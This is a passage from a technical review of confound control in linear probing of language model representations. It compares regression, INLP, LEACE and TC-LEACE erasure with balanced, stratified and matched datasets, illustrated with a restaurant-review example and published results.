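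Some signal remained after the regression. In a control on GPT-2 124M, the probe trained on real labels reached a partial correlation of 0.292, while probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.014 over ten attempts, and none matched it. The procedure therefore doesn't create the correlation by itself. However, the two covariates don't seem to capture everything about confidence, which the shuffled labels can't test. When Carmichael added the entropy of the output distribution, the partial correlation fell from 0.289 to 0.211. When he instead added the predictions of a small neural network trained on the model's last layer, the partial correlation at the best layer fell from 0.288 to 0.140. Some signal remains in both cases, but its size depends heavily on how fully the covariates describe the output.

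### Iterative null-space projection

Regression needs a confound label for every example. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced an erasure method that doesn't, called iterative null-space projection (INLP). To remove the food opinion, a researcher would:

1. Train a linear probe to predict food from the representations.
2. Delete the direction that the probe reads, by projecting every representation onto the space perpendicular to it. This is the probe's null space, where its weighted sum is always zero.
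3. Train a new probe for food on the projected representations.
4. Repeat until no linear probe beats always guessing the more common label.

Each projection makes one linear probe useless, but another can often still predict the property from a different direction, so the method has to repeat the projection. The goal is called linear guarding, meaning that no linear classifier can predict the property better than it could from the label frequencies alone.

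In their main test, they removed gender associations from static embeddings of 15,000 gendered words and 7,500 neutral ones. A linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds of removal. A neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%, as expected, since the method targets linear classifiers.

INLP has a more serious problem when the confound correlates with the target. In the restaurant example, suppose the first probe finds exactly the right direction, v. Deleting v leaves Tu, which is the ideal result. But Tu still predicts food with 90% accuracy, so INLP runs another round and deletes u, which leaves nothing of either opinion.

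Ravfogel and colleagues noticed a related issue and proposed training the probe in each round only on examples from one randomly chosen class of the target. Among reviews that are all positive about the service, Tu is constant and can't predict food, so INLP would stop after deleting v. This version needs target labels as well as confound labels.

### What projection does to a clean classifier

Kumar, Tan and Sharma proved that INLP can fail in its first round too. INLP trains a probe to find the direction to delete. By their lemma on maximum-margin probes, that probe can mix in a correlated property, and INLP then deletes the wrong direction.

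The earlier example with four reviews illustrates this if service and food swap roles. With coordinates written as (service, food), the two reviews that are positive about the food are then at (1, 1) and (−1, 3), the two negative ones are at (−1, −1) and (1, −3), and the maximum-margin probe for food weights both coordinates equally. Projecting out that direction replaces the service coordinate with half the difference between service and food, so the four reviews have service values of 0, −2, 0 and 2. A classifier that uses only the service coordinate got all four reviews right before the projection. Now it gives two of them a score of 0, which doesn't favor either class, and its score depends on food.

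Their theorem on null-space projection has two parts:

- **The first step does damage that later steps can't undo.** If the probe uses both properties, the projection mixes them. If it happens to use only the target's features, the projection damages those and leaves the confound untouched.
- **Repetition shrinks the representation.** Each projection that removes a new direction reduces the length of the vectors, so enough rounds can destroy everything.

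The proof assumes a frozen representation that stores the two properties in separate coordinates, which should make removal easy. Kumar and colleagues then tested real networks without those assumptions, on four datasets:

| Dataset | Target | Confound |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | Whether the sentence contains a number word | Sentence length |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | Whether the second sentence contradicts the first | Negation words such as "no" and "never" |
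| Twitter-PAN16 | Whether a tweet mentions another user | The author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Whether a tweet is positive or negative | The author's race |

The researchers first trained a clean classifier for each target, using only examples with the same value of the confound so that the confound couldn't help predict the target. They then froze the classifier and ran INLP to remove the confound. Since the classifier didn't use the confound, a successful removal should not have changed its accuracy.

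On the synthetic data, accuracy eventually fell to 50%, which is chance level, at every agreement rate tested, and it fell faster at higher rates. On MultiNLI, it fell to chance at every agreement rate except 0.5, where the target and confound are uncorrelated. On the two Twitter datasets, it ended below 60%.

Stopping before accuracy drops much can make things worse. With synthetic data at an agreement rate of 0.8, accuracy began to drop at the seventh projection. By then, the procedure had made a classifier that originally ignored sentence length depend on it, and changing only the length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

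They also tested adversarial removal, which trains the network to do well on the target while a probe for the confound does badly. They measured success by comparing the classifier's accuracy on conflict cases with a clean classifier's. The score is 0 when the two are equal, and 0.25 when the clean classifier gets 80% of conflict cases right and the tested one gets 60%. Adversarial training lowered this score on MultiNLI but left it well above zero. It brought no significant improvement on the other datasets, and it made a clean MultiNLI classifier start to use negation.

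On MultiNLI, the confound probe's accuracy after adversarial training stopped at about the agreement rate. Perfect removal would give the same result, because the target alone predicts the confound that well, so this accuracy doesn't show whether the removal worked.

These results also undermine a popular way to test whether a network uses a property. Amnesic probing removes the property with INLP and treats a drop in the network's performance as evidence that the network used it. Kumar's clean classifiers did not use the confound, but their performance still dropped after the removal.

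### LEACE

*LEACE* (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, which removes the property in one step, without training a probe. The method rests on a proof that a property is linearly guarded exactly when every class has the same average representation, or equivalently, when no activation has any covariance with the property.

With a yes/no confound, LEACE therefore only has to close the gap between two averages. It does so in three steps:

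1. Whiten the representations, which means rescaling and rotating them so that every direction has equal variance and no two are correlated.
2. Project out the direction that separates the two averages in the whitened space. A property with k classes takes up to k − 1 directions.
3. Reverse the whitening.

Because of the whitening, this transformation changes the representations least, in mean squared distance, of all the linear transformations that equalize the averages. A plain perpendicular projection also equalizes the averages but removes more of the original variation.

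To remove part of speech from BERT, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, while INLP deleted 360 over 20 rounds and a linear probe still did better than guessing the most common tag. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) describes an earlier method that projects out the difference between the class averages without whitening. Its single projection removed gender from word embeddings about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the remaining space less.

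The choice of method can change a scientific conclusion. With INLP, removing part of speech from a single layer of BERT hurt its word predictions most at layer 6. With LEACE, the effect was largest at layer 11 and only mild before layer 8. *LEACE* also reports that removing part of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions had no visible effect. A cruder eraser raised the loss to 3.24, so most of that increase must come from removing other information. Some of the increase to 1.73 may too, because equalizing the averages also removes part of anything that correlates with part of speech.

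### What the guarantee leaves open

LEACE guarantees that no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess on the data used to fit LEACE. The guarantee covers cross-entropy and every other convex loss, including those normally used to train linear probes, but it doesn't cover accuracy. It holds for the restaurant residuals because both food groups average 0, yet a threshold at 0 gets the food opinion right in 90% of reviews. Training wouldn't find that threshold, because the few conflict cases lie so far on the wrong side that they cancel out the rest.

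He and colleagues measured the other gaps by applying LEACE to 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, in a collection of celebrity photographs. A linear probe for the erased attribute had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, as the proof requires. On new people it averaged 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the image model. A small neural network averaged 0.86 to 0.90.

A linear probe can't use that nonlinear trace, so the trace matters less for a study that uses only linear probes than for a claim that the network no longer contains the property. Later layers are nonlinear and might use the trace to recover the property.

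Researchers have since built several nonlinear erasers. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaced INLP's linear probe with a neural network and moved each representation to that network's decision boundary, which avoids the shrinking that Kumar and colleagues described. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports settings in which probes fall to near-random accuracy, and erasure gets stronger as the method keeps fewer dimensions. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) erased gradually and tracked how much useful information was lost. It found a better trade-off between erasure and useful information in representations from more capable models, which keep properties more separate. *MANCE* (2026) can be added to any of these methods to restrict the edits to regions where natural representations lie.

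None of these methods can guarantee protection against every possible probe. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method could without detailed knowledge of how the data were generated, because a representation might contain the property in encrypted form.

### Erasing within each target class

A stronger erasure method doesn't help if its objective is wrong. In the restaurant example, the averages for the two food groups differ by 2(0.8u + v), so LEACE deletes the direction 0.8u + v. Without noise, this leaves (T − 0.8N)u, the same residual as regression on food alone. LEACE would therefore also fail Kumar's test, since a clean service classifier would start to depend on food.

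He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable. Suppose a linear score depends on food only through service, and its average is d higher for service-positive reviews than for service-negative ones. Service is positive in 90% of food-positive reviews and 10% of food-negative ones, so the score's average differs by 0.8d between the food groups. LEACE requires that difference to be zero, so d must also be zero. An eraser that equalizes the food groups' averages must therefore either destroy the linear service signal or leave a linear trace of food among reviews with the same service opinion.

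*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) extends LEACE by also requiring that the covariance with the target stay the same. The conflict remains because the method still equalizes the groups. For a yes/no confound, it also deletes the same direction as LEACE, so a linear probe retrained without a weight penalty makes the same predictions after either method.

The original LEACE experiments show a sign of this problem. They measured how much a profession classifier's accuracy differed between men and women in the same profession, using BERT's representations of short biographies. Erasing gender from the representations reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the erased representations raised it to 0.158.

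He and colleagues therefore changed the goal. TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE) calculates the covariance with the confound separately within each target class and removes only the directions of those covariances, at most two for a yes/no target and confound. In the restaurant example, both directions are v, so Tu is unchanged. On the fitting data, every linear probe then gives the same average score to food-positive and food-negative reviews with the same service opinion. This rules out the T + aN problem on that data, at least on average.

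The table gives AUROCs for the chest X-rays, using representations from RAD-DINO, a model trained on such images.

| What the probe predicts | Original | After LEACE | After TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
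| Chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis, better of the two probe types | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE lowered the linear pneumothorax probe's score by 0.176, and TC-LEACE lowered it by 0.042. Before erasure, the linear probe distinguished treated pneumothoraces from healthy lungs better than it did untreated ones. After LEACE, it did worse on the treated ones, where target and confound agree, as the restaurant example predicts.

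TC-LEACE did not remove more information about the chest tube than LEACE did on new patients, partly because it had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from only about 100 X-rays that showed a tube without a pneumothorax. When the researchers fitted and tested on the same images, a linear probe for the tube scored 0.50 and 0.48 within the two diagnosis groups after TC-LEACE, compared with 0.56 and 0.53 after LEACE. Even then, the guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks.

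The benefit also depends on a strong correlation. Most of the celebrity attributes were only weakly correlated, and across all 85 pairs the improvement for the linear target probe wasn't significant on the test the researchers had chosen in advance, after correction for multiple tests. The improvement was clear only in the most strongly correlated third of pairs. In the most weakly correlated third, TC-LEACE did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes two directions where LEACE removes one.

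Nonlinear erasure has the same problem. Suppose a representation is completely independent of the food opinion but still informative about the service opinion. If the two opinions correlate, the representation must reveal something about food among reviews with the same service opinion. Anyone who erases a confound before probing should therefore test for it within each target class, using both linear and nonlinear probes.

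At an agreement rate of 0.5, the forced difference of 0.8d becomes zero and the conflict disappears. Regressing h on food alone then gives the coefficient v, and subtracting Nv leaves Tu, so the service labels aren't needed.

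## Balanced, stratified and matched datasets

A researcher can remove the correlation between the food and service opinions from the data instead of removing the food opinion from the representation. Only 200 of the 2,000 restaurant reviews are conflict cases, 100 of each kind, and how much a design can achieve depends mostly on how it uses them.

### Equal cells and equal weights

To downsample, the researcher keeps the 100 reviews in each conflict cell, draws 100 at random from each of the two large cells and discards the other 1,600, leaving 400 reviews. Half of the reviews in each service class are now positive about the food, so the food opinion can't predict the service opinion.

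Reweighting holds the same proportions fixed but keeps all 2,000 reviews. Each review counts in inverse proportion to the size of its cell, either in the training loss or in the test score. A review in a large cell gets a weight of 0.556 and one in a small cell gets 5, so every cell has a total weight of 500. But 200 reviews now carry half the weight, which makes any average less precise. The effective sample size measures this loss:

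n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 2,000² / 5,556 = 720.

If reviews vary equally within each cell, a weighted average is about as precise as an unweighted average of 720 balanced reviews. With n reviews and an agreement rate a of at least 0.5, downsampling leaves 2n(1 − a) reviews and reweighting has an effective size of 4na(1 − a), which is never more than twice as many. For 2,000 reviews at an agreement rate of 0.99, downsampling leaves 40 and reweighting has an effective size of about 79. Joint regression also loses precision. Its standard errors were 1.67 times as large at an agreement rate of 0.9, and 2,000 divided by 1.67 squared is again about 720.

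Reweighting the training loss sometimes has no effect on the final probe. If a linear probe can separate the training reviews perfectly, logistic regression without a penalty on the probe's weights still approaches the maximum-margin solution, which depends on where the reviews lie and not on their weights in the loss. Adding a penalty or stopping training early restores some of the effect.

### Scores within each stratum

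A researcher can also leave the data unchanged and report the probe's accuracy in each of the four cells. Both opinions are constant within a cell, so a difference between two cells with the same service opinion can't come from service labels. The main difficulty is noise. If the test set is a fifth of the data, each conflict cell has 20 reviews, and an 80% accuracy in one of them has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

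Accuracy by cell still can't show that the score T + 0.6N depends on food, because that score classifies every review correctly. Klein therefore also used AUROC to measure how well a probe's score ranks texts by the confound within each target class. The AUROC for T + 0.6N is 1 in both service classes, while a score that ignored food would get 0.5.

Strata can also be ranges of a continuous variable. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) evaluated structural probes, which recover a sentence's dependency tree, where each word is linked to the word that governs it. A structural probe learns a linear transformation after which the distance between two word vectors approximates the number of links between the words. Researchers usually report one score for a whole corpus, but Diego-Simón and his coauthors divided the links into strata. Accuracy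 was lower when the linked words were farther apart in the sentence or deeper in the tree, but it hardly changed with how predictable the words were.

Distance and depth are related in natural text, so the researchers also generated 80,000 sentences from templates that vary them separately. Adding adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lengthens the distance from subject to verb without adding another noun. A distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In nested sentences such as "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the innermost subject and verb are the deepest pair but also the closest, and the probe did better on them than on the outer pairs. Its accuracy therefore seems to depend more on distance than on depth. One likely cause is that most links in the training data join neighbouring words. The researchers suggest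 training on controlled sentences too.

### Matched pairs

A matched pair consists of two versions of a text that differ only in the target, such as "The waiter was friendly. The soup was cold." and "The waiter was rude. The soup was cold." Everything else in the text stays the same, including properties that nobody has labelled. But the words that express the target have to change, so a probe may still learn a list of words such as "friendly" and "rude".

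Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, extended pairs to sets of four. Each of their 100 sets starts with a scenario that has an unstated constraint. A well-known example is whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, since the car has to be there too. They then wrote three other versions of each scenario: one without the constraint, one that states it outright, and one that contains a neutral sentence of similar length instead. Comparing the last two shows whether a model improves because the constraint is stated or only because the prompt has an extra sentence.

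The probes distinguished the original scenarios from the versions without the constraint with 94.5% accuracy on Qwen3-14B and 88.0% on GPT-OSS-20B. That comparison did not use the neutral sentence. If the writers tended to use similar phrases to remove constraints, the probes could have learned those phrases.

Li and colleagues kept all versions of a scenario in the same cross-validation fold. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) studied probes for demographic groups, using 340 pairs per dimension, such as gender. It kept each pair in one fold, and did the same for each sentence context. Splitting a pair between training and test sets can push a probe below chance. For example, the training set might contain the friendly waiter and the test set the rude one. The two texts have almost the same representation but opposite labels, so a probe that has partly memorized the training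 texts will tend to mislabel the test text.

When editing isn't possible, a researcher can match examples statistically. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) used probes to track categories of word meaning during a language model's training. Its control probes replaced the words in a real category with random tokens from the same bins of frequency, length and several other properties. If probes on the real category do no better than the control probes, those properties may explain the result.

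### Conflict cases and held-out words

Testing only on conflict cases reverses the correlation in the probe's training data. This test exposes a probe that relies only on the food opinion, but a high score is less informative. Klein points out that a score equal to −N would rank the conflict cases perfectly, because in those cases a bad opinion of the food always goes with a good opinion of the service. The score on the other reviews therefore needs to be reported as well.

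Holding out words addresses the lookup-table problem. If every occurrence of "walk" is in the test set, a probe can't have memorized its tag, though it may still have learned the tag from "stroll", since words with similar meanings have similar vectors. Similarly, holding out templates, the fixed sentences into which researchers insert words, prevents a probe from memorizing the templates it is tested on.

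*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) combined this with matched pairs. Both sentences in a pair contained the same morally loaded verb and differed only in words that carry little moral information by themselves. Single words predicted the label with a score of 0.63, whereas a probe reached 0.85 on sentence constructions absent from its training data. This makes it unlikely that the probe relied on a list of moral words. The paper also argues that no probe reading a single surface feature could reach that score, which is too strong, because a feature such as sentence length could differ in the same way in every construction.

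Data from a different source is often a harder test than different words. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes on texts by language learners beat a baseline by an average of 0.141 on the collections used in training and by 0.043 on a new collection. On the scale used, 1 is perfect agreement.

### Balancing against two confounds separately

Suppose a researcher has no food labels and instead balances the service opinion against whether the phrase about the food contains "not" and whether its adjective is "good" or "bad".

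| Phrase about the food | Positive about service | Negative about service |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | 90 | 10 |
| "not bad" | 90 | 10 |
| "bad" | 10 | 90 |
| "not good" | 10 | 90 |

Of the 200 reviews with "not", 100 are positive about the service, as are 100 of the 200 with "good", so neither word alone predicts the service opinion. Together, the two words determine the food opinion, which predicts the service opinion 90% of the time. A linear probe couldn't combine the two features itself, but the network has probably already done so, in which case the probe only needs to read the result.

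The remedy is to balance the service opinion within every combination of the confounds. With k yes/no confounds, there are 2^(k+1) cells to fill, so ten confounds would give 2,048 cells, more than the dataset's 2,000 reviews. When full balance is impossible, the researcher can at least check for remaining imbalance by training a decision tree to predict the target from all the confound labels at once. The tree should do no better than chance on held-out data.

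### Balancing the training set or the test set

Balancing the training set changes what the probe learns, while balancing the test set changes only what the researcher can detect. Suppose a representation has two coordinates, T for the service opinion and N for the food opinion, each coded as +1 or −1 with added noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 for service and 0.5 for food, so the food opinion is easier to read. The table shows the accuracy of a probe for service fitted by least squares to a large sample.

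| Training data | Test at agreement 0.9 | Test with equal cells | Conflict cases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate 0.9 | 92% | 69% | 40% |
| Equal cells | 84% | 84% | 84% |

The probe trained on correlated reviews scores higher than the probe trained on equal cells when the test reviews have the same correlation. On conflict cases it does worse than chance, because it gives food 1.3 times as much weight as service. The probe trained on equal cells gives food no weight. Because it doesn't use the correlation, it is worse for sorting new reviews from the same source but better for measuring service.

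A poor score on a balanced test set therefore doesn't mean that the representation lacks the target. In the table, retraining on balanced data raises the score from 69% to 84% with the same representation. Balancing the training data but testing only on correlated data is also a mistake, because any remaining dependence on food would improve the score.

Equal cell counts don't guarantee that a probe ignores the confounding factor either. The four reviews used earlier to illustrate the maximum-margin problem, at (1, 1), (3, −1), (−1, −1) and (−3, 1), form a balanced dataset with one review in each cell. The maximum-margin probe still weights service and food equally, because the service signal has strength 3 when service and food conflict and 1 when they agree. A probe that uses the difference between the class averages, (2, 0) and (−2, 0), would ignore food.

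Comparisons between training sets are easier to interpret if the test texts stay the same. Klein trained probes on samples with different agreement rates but tested them all on one pool of texts, changing only the weights of the four cells. The results of this decorrelated training are in the next section.

### Pseudowords in place of content words

Words related in meaning are often linked in grammar too, so a syntactic probe might correctly link "dog" and "barks" just because dogs bark. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tested this in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* by replacing the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in a test set with pseudowords, which look like English but mean nothing. They kept the word endings, function words and word order, so each new sentence had the same syntax tree as the original. Linguists call such text Jabberwocky, after Lewis Carroll's poem.

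They trained two kinds of probe on BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa using ordinary sentences, then tested them on both versions of the test set. They scored one probe by the share of links it identified, and this score fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across the three models. BERT still scored 20.4 points above a baseline that used only each word's static embedding and position.

Much more of the advantage disappeared with the structural probe, which they scored by the rank correlation between true and predicted tree distances. They compared the models with a baseline that ignores the words and predicts the most typical tree for the sentence's length. BERT's lead fell from 0.078 to 0.037 and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, below the 0.584 from linking each word to its neighbour.

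Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes relied partly on meaning, but they explicitly decline to conclude that the models don't encode syntax. This reading is right because they balanced only the test set. A probe trained on pseudowords might have found a direction that depends less on meaning, but they had only 1,361 pseudowords, too few for training.

The drop could also occur because a network that has never seen a word may represent the whole sentence poorly, even if the probe uses only syntax. In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) avoided this by replacing each content word with a real word that appears elsewhere in the same grammatical role and with the same kinds of dependents. The resulting sentences are nonsense made of familiar words. The score was the share of words for which a probe correctly identified both the governing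 word and the type of relation. On English, it fell from 67.9% to 63.8% for multilingual BERT and from 52.2% to 45.7% for mGPT, a multilingual model that processes text only from left to right. Across five languages, both models lost the most on Arabic, 8.3 and 13.5 points respectively.

These losses aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the probes, models and scores differ. They suggest that most of what a syntactic probe finds remains when the word combinations stop making sense. But each replacement word often fills that role, so the probe can still get some help from the word itself.

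Replacing words carelessly can introduce grammatical errors, and the resulting drop in probe scores can look like a dependence on meaning. Arps and his coauthors asked native speakers to rate sentences made with their method and with an older one that matched only part of speech and word form. The speakers judged 78% of the new English sentences grammatical, compared with 36% of the older kind. In German, the figures were 73% and 10%. Probes also scored worse when the researchers stopped matching grammatical roles.

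*Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) shuffles the content words of a large web corpus among positions with the same detailed grammatical tag. This method could produce nonsense in almost any quantity, which would avoid the shortage of pseudowords for training. The German ratings cast doubt on the paper's claim that the result is guaranteed to be grammatical, because such tags usually don't record whether a verb takes an object.

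### A recent dataset with every combination

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, built a balanced dataset from the start to test whether a language model's hidden states show what a user's request will require before the model writes its answer. They divided requests into eight classes using every combination of three yes/no properties: whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world, such as by making a booking. Each class has 200 training requests.

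Half of the training requests came mostly from existing benchmarks, where each class may have its own style. For the other half, a language model wrote families of eight requests, one per class, all in the same scenario, so the topic can't reveal the class. The researchers kept each family in a single split and reserved five of the 25 subject areas for testing. Separate linear probes for the three properties were all correct on 92.5% to 94.8% of the 920 test requests, depending on the model.

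They then tested the probes on 220 requests with misleading wording. One asks how many cables appear in a report titled "Current Stock". The title suggests that answering requires looking up live inventory, but the number is already in the request. On this set, the probes beat the best classifier based on the words or a sentence embedding by 20 to 24 points, which is good evidence that the probes rely on more than vocabulary.

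The selection of the misleading requests may have widened that gap. A language model wrote them, and the researchers kept only those for which another language model independently recovered the intended labels. This filter removes ambiguous requests, but it also favours requests that language models handle well, and the word-based classifiers had no such advantage.

### Proxies that nobody labelled

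Balancing two variables against each other can still leave either one correlated with a third. Suppose that in every food group, 70% of the reviews that praise the service and 30% of those that criticize it come from expensive restaurants. In the balanced set of 400 reviews, price still predicts the service opinion with 70% accuracy.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, measured this kind of problem in whole image-recognition networks. They trained a second classifier to guess the gender of the person in a picture from the network's predictions about objects or actions. They compared its accuracy with the accuracy possible from the true labels, after adding random errors to those labels to match the network's performance. The excess accuracy from the network's predictions shows how strongly its errors correlate with gender.

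| Dataset | Training data | Gender guessed from predictions | Expected from equally accurate labels | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (objects) | Original | 70.5% | 60.5% | 9.9 |
| COCO (objects) | Balanced | 63.2% | 52.9% | 10.4 |
| imSitu (actions) | Original | 76.9% | 56.5% | 20.5 |
| imSitu (actions) | Balanced | 74.8% | 53.2% | 21.6 |

Balancing reduced how much the object predictions revealed about gender, but the excess remained as large as before. The researchers suspect that unlabelled features are the cause. For example, a dataset might have equal numbers of men and women cooking, but children might often appear in cooking scenes and appear more often with women. A network that associates children with cooking would then predict cooking more often for women. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly. The balanced COCO set also had only 6,156 images instead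 of 22,826, and the network trained on it was less accurate.

They used adversarial training to remove gender from the network's internal representation. The excess on COCO fell from 9.9 to 4.6 points with the original data and to 2.5 with balanced data. Kumar's results on adversarial removal are still a reason to test what gender information remains.

Matched pairs are a more direct remedy in a probing study because both versions of a review describe the same restaurant. Where pairs aren't available, the researcher can train a classifier on the words in the balanced texts and check which ones it weights most heavily. "Friendly" would be expected, but "sommelier" would suggest that price is still a confound, which the researcher could then label and balance too.

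### Counterbalancing and cross-validation

Even when a dataset is balanced as a whole, every training set drawn from it can be unbalanced. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example from brain imaging with four runs, each containing one trial of condition A and one of condition B. A comes first in two runs and B in the other two. The measurement is 10 in every first trial and 20 in every second trial, whatever the condition, so both conditions average 15.

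Suppose the researcher holds out a run in which A came first. In the three remaining runs, A came first only once, so A averages 16.7 and B averages 13.3. The classifier learns to label high values as A. In the held-out run, A is 10 and B is 20, so it gets both wrong. The same happens whichever run the researcher holds out, so the accuracy is 0%.

The restaurant data can produce a milder version. Suppose a researcher divides the 400 balanced reviews into ten folds, each with 20 reviews from either service class, and the representation encodes only the food opinion. If one fold happens to have an agreement rate of 60%, the other 360 reviews have a rate of 48.9%. A probe trained on those 360 learns to predict good service from bad food, and its accuracy on the held-out fold is 40%. If the fold's agreement rate is below 50% instead, the probe learns to predict good service from good food and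 again scores below 50%. When the representation also encodes the service opinion, this bias can hide part of a real effect.

The remedy is to balance every fold on the target and confound together. Software for stratified splitting normally balances only the variable it is given, so that variable should be the four-cell label. In the brain-imaging example, Görgen and colleagues held out two runs at a time, one in each order, and got exactly 50% accuracy. Choosing the order at random also gave 50% on average over many experiments, but each experiment gave 0%, 75% or 100%.

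They also recommend a check that researchers can do before collecting data, which is to run the same analysis with a design variable in place of the measurements. Here, that means giving the probe the food label instead of the representation, with the same folds. A result above or below chance indicates a problem. A t-test on the same variable would miss the problem because t-tests don't split the data.

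### Unusual texts in the rare cells

Downsampling and reweighting both give more influence to conflict cases, which may be unusual in other ways. People who loved the service and hated the food may write longer reviews or say "but" more often. A finding from such reviews might not apply to ordinary ones.

Labelling errors are also more common among the conflict cases. Suppose the true agreement rate is 0.9 in a set of 2,000 reviews, and annotators get the service opinion wrong in 2% of them. Of the 1,800 reviews in which the opinions really agree, 36 are mislabelled as conflict cases, while 4 of the 200 real conflict cases are mislabelled as agreeing. As a result, 36 of the 232 apparent conflict cases, or 16%, have the wrong service label, and a perfect service probe would score only 84% on them. Since there are few conflict cases, the researcher can have someone reread them all.

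The effect of word rarity is similarly hard to isolate. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested language models on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences while varying how common the words were. Average accuracy on one test of passives fell from 80.4% with common words to 65.8% with the rarest, but on a test of causative verbs it barely changed, from 73.8% to 74.1%. The paper warns against attributing such changes to rarity alone, because a rare verb may also allow fewer sentence patterns or be unfamiliar in the pattern tested. Collecting more natural examples of the rare combination would help, as would reporting their length, source and vocabulary alongside those of the common ones.

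### New cues and missing combinations

Writing new texts fills the empty cells but can introduce new patterns. A template may put the target word in the same position every time, or a language model may phrase one class more formally than another. The same problem arises with prompt wrappers, the fixed instructions around a text.

Researchers have several ways to check for such cues. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* includes paraphrases to test whether its results depend on the regularity of the templates. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) matched pseudowords to the original words in length and letter patterns, and an automatic audit confirmed that each sentence differed from its original only in the intended words. Edits also need a check on meaning. Klein used two language models to judge whether edits to restaurant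 reviews changed only the food opinion, and both accepted only 41% of them. The accepted edits are cleaner, but they may over-represent reviews that are easy to edit.

Some combinations can't be found or written. In COCO, most pictures are labeled with several objects, so removing one to balance one object can unbalance another. Wang and colleagues couldn't reach exact balance and accepted a gender ratio of up to 1.08 for each object. *Learning to Read Out* also relaxes its matching criteria when a bin contains no suitable token. Approximate matching is reasonable if the researcher reports the remaining differences and tests whether they predict the target.

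Collecting more data can't balance a dataset when the definition of the target rules out one of the necessary combinations. Choo and colleagues used only a request's explicit verbs to decide whether it requires changing the world, so "find a hotel" doesn't count even if the user plans to book one. Their probe for this property was 99.2% accurate on Llama 3.1 8B. But under that definition, every request that requires a change contains a verb expressing it, so balanced data can't show whether the probe detects the requirement or the verb. To find out, a researcher would have to change the definition, for example by labelling what users intend.

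## Experiments in which the correlation is set by the researcher

A researcher with enough reviews in all four cells can also unbalance them on purpose. They train a probe on reviews in which the service and food opinions agree 90% of the time, then test it on reviews where the two opinions are unrelated, or where someone has rewritten only the remarks about the food. Repeating this with a training set in which the opinions agree half the time shows how much of the probe's dependence on food came from the correlation.

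Some studies report an agreement rate and others a correlation. If both variables are binary and each value is equally common, an agreement rate of a corresponds to a correlation of 2a − 1, so agreement rates of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 correspond to correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.8.

### Measuring how far the score moves

Klein trained probes at those three agreement rates in four main settings. The last column of the table shows how many confound edits passed the checks described below.

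| Texts | Target | Confound | Accepted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews (CEBaB) | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 86 of 210 |
| Short biographies (BiasBios) | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 1,451 of 1,561 |
| Amazon product reviews | Negative or positive | Whether the text contains a negation | 834 of 1,427 |
| Amazon product reviews | Negative or positive | Whether the writer refers to themselves | 736 of 1,083 |

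Klein took representations from seven layers in each of two language models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, and averaged them over the words of each text. At each layer, Klein fitted ten ordinary linear probes: the difference between the class averages, five logistic regressions with different weight penalties, and four versions of partial least squares, which first compresses the activations into a few directions related to the target. This gave 70 probes per model and setting. Klein trained each probe on 2,000 texts and repeated the training on three samples.

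Klein scored every probe in several ways:

- **Decodability** is the AUROC for the target at the agreement rate used in training.
- **Leakage** is how far the AUROC for the confound, computed within each target class, lies from 0.5. Klein averaged it over the two classes.
- **The conflict score** is the AUROC for the target on the conflict cases alone.
- **The confound shift** is the average change in the probe's score when an edit reverses only the confound, divided by the gap between the two target classes' average scores in balanced data. It is positive if the score moves the way the training correlation would predict.
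- **The target shift** is the same calculation for edits that reverse only the target. Klein had such edits only for the restaurant reviews.

A confound shift of 1 would mean that rewriting the remarks about the food changes the service score as much as replacing a typical bad-service review with a typical good-service one.

Here is how the measures treat three noiseless scores, with T and N each 0 or 1 and an agreement rate of 0.9 in training:

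| Measure | T | T + 0.6N | T + 3N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodability | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Leakage | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Conflict score | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Confound shift | 0 | 0.6 | 3 |
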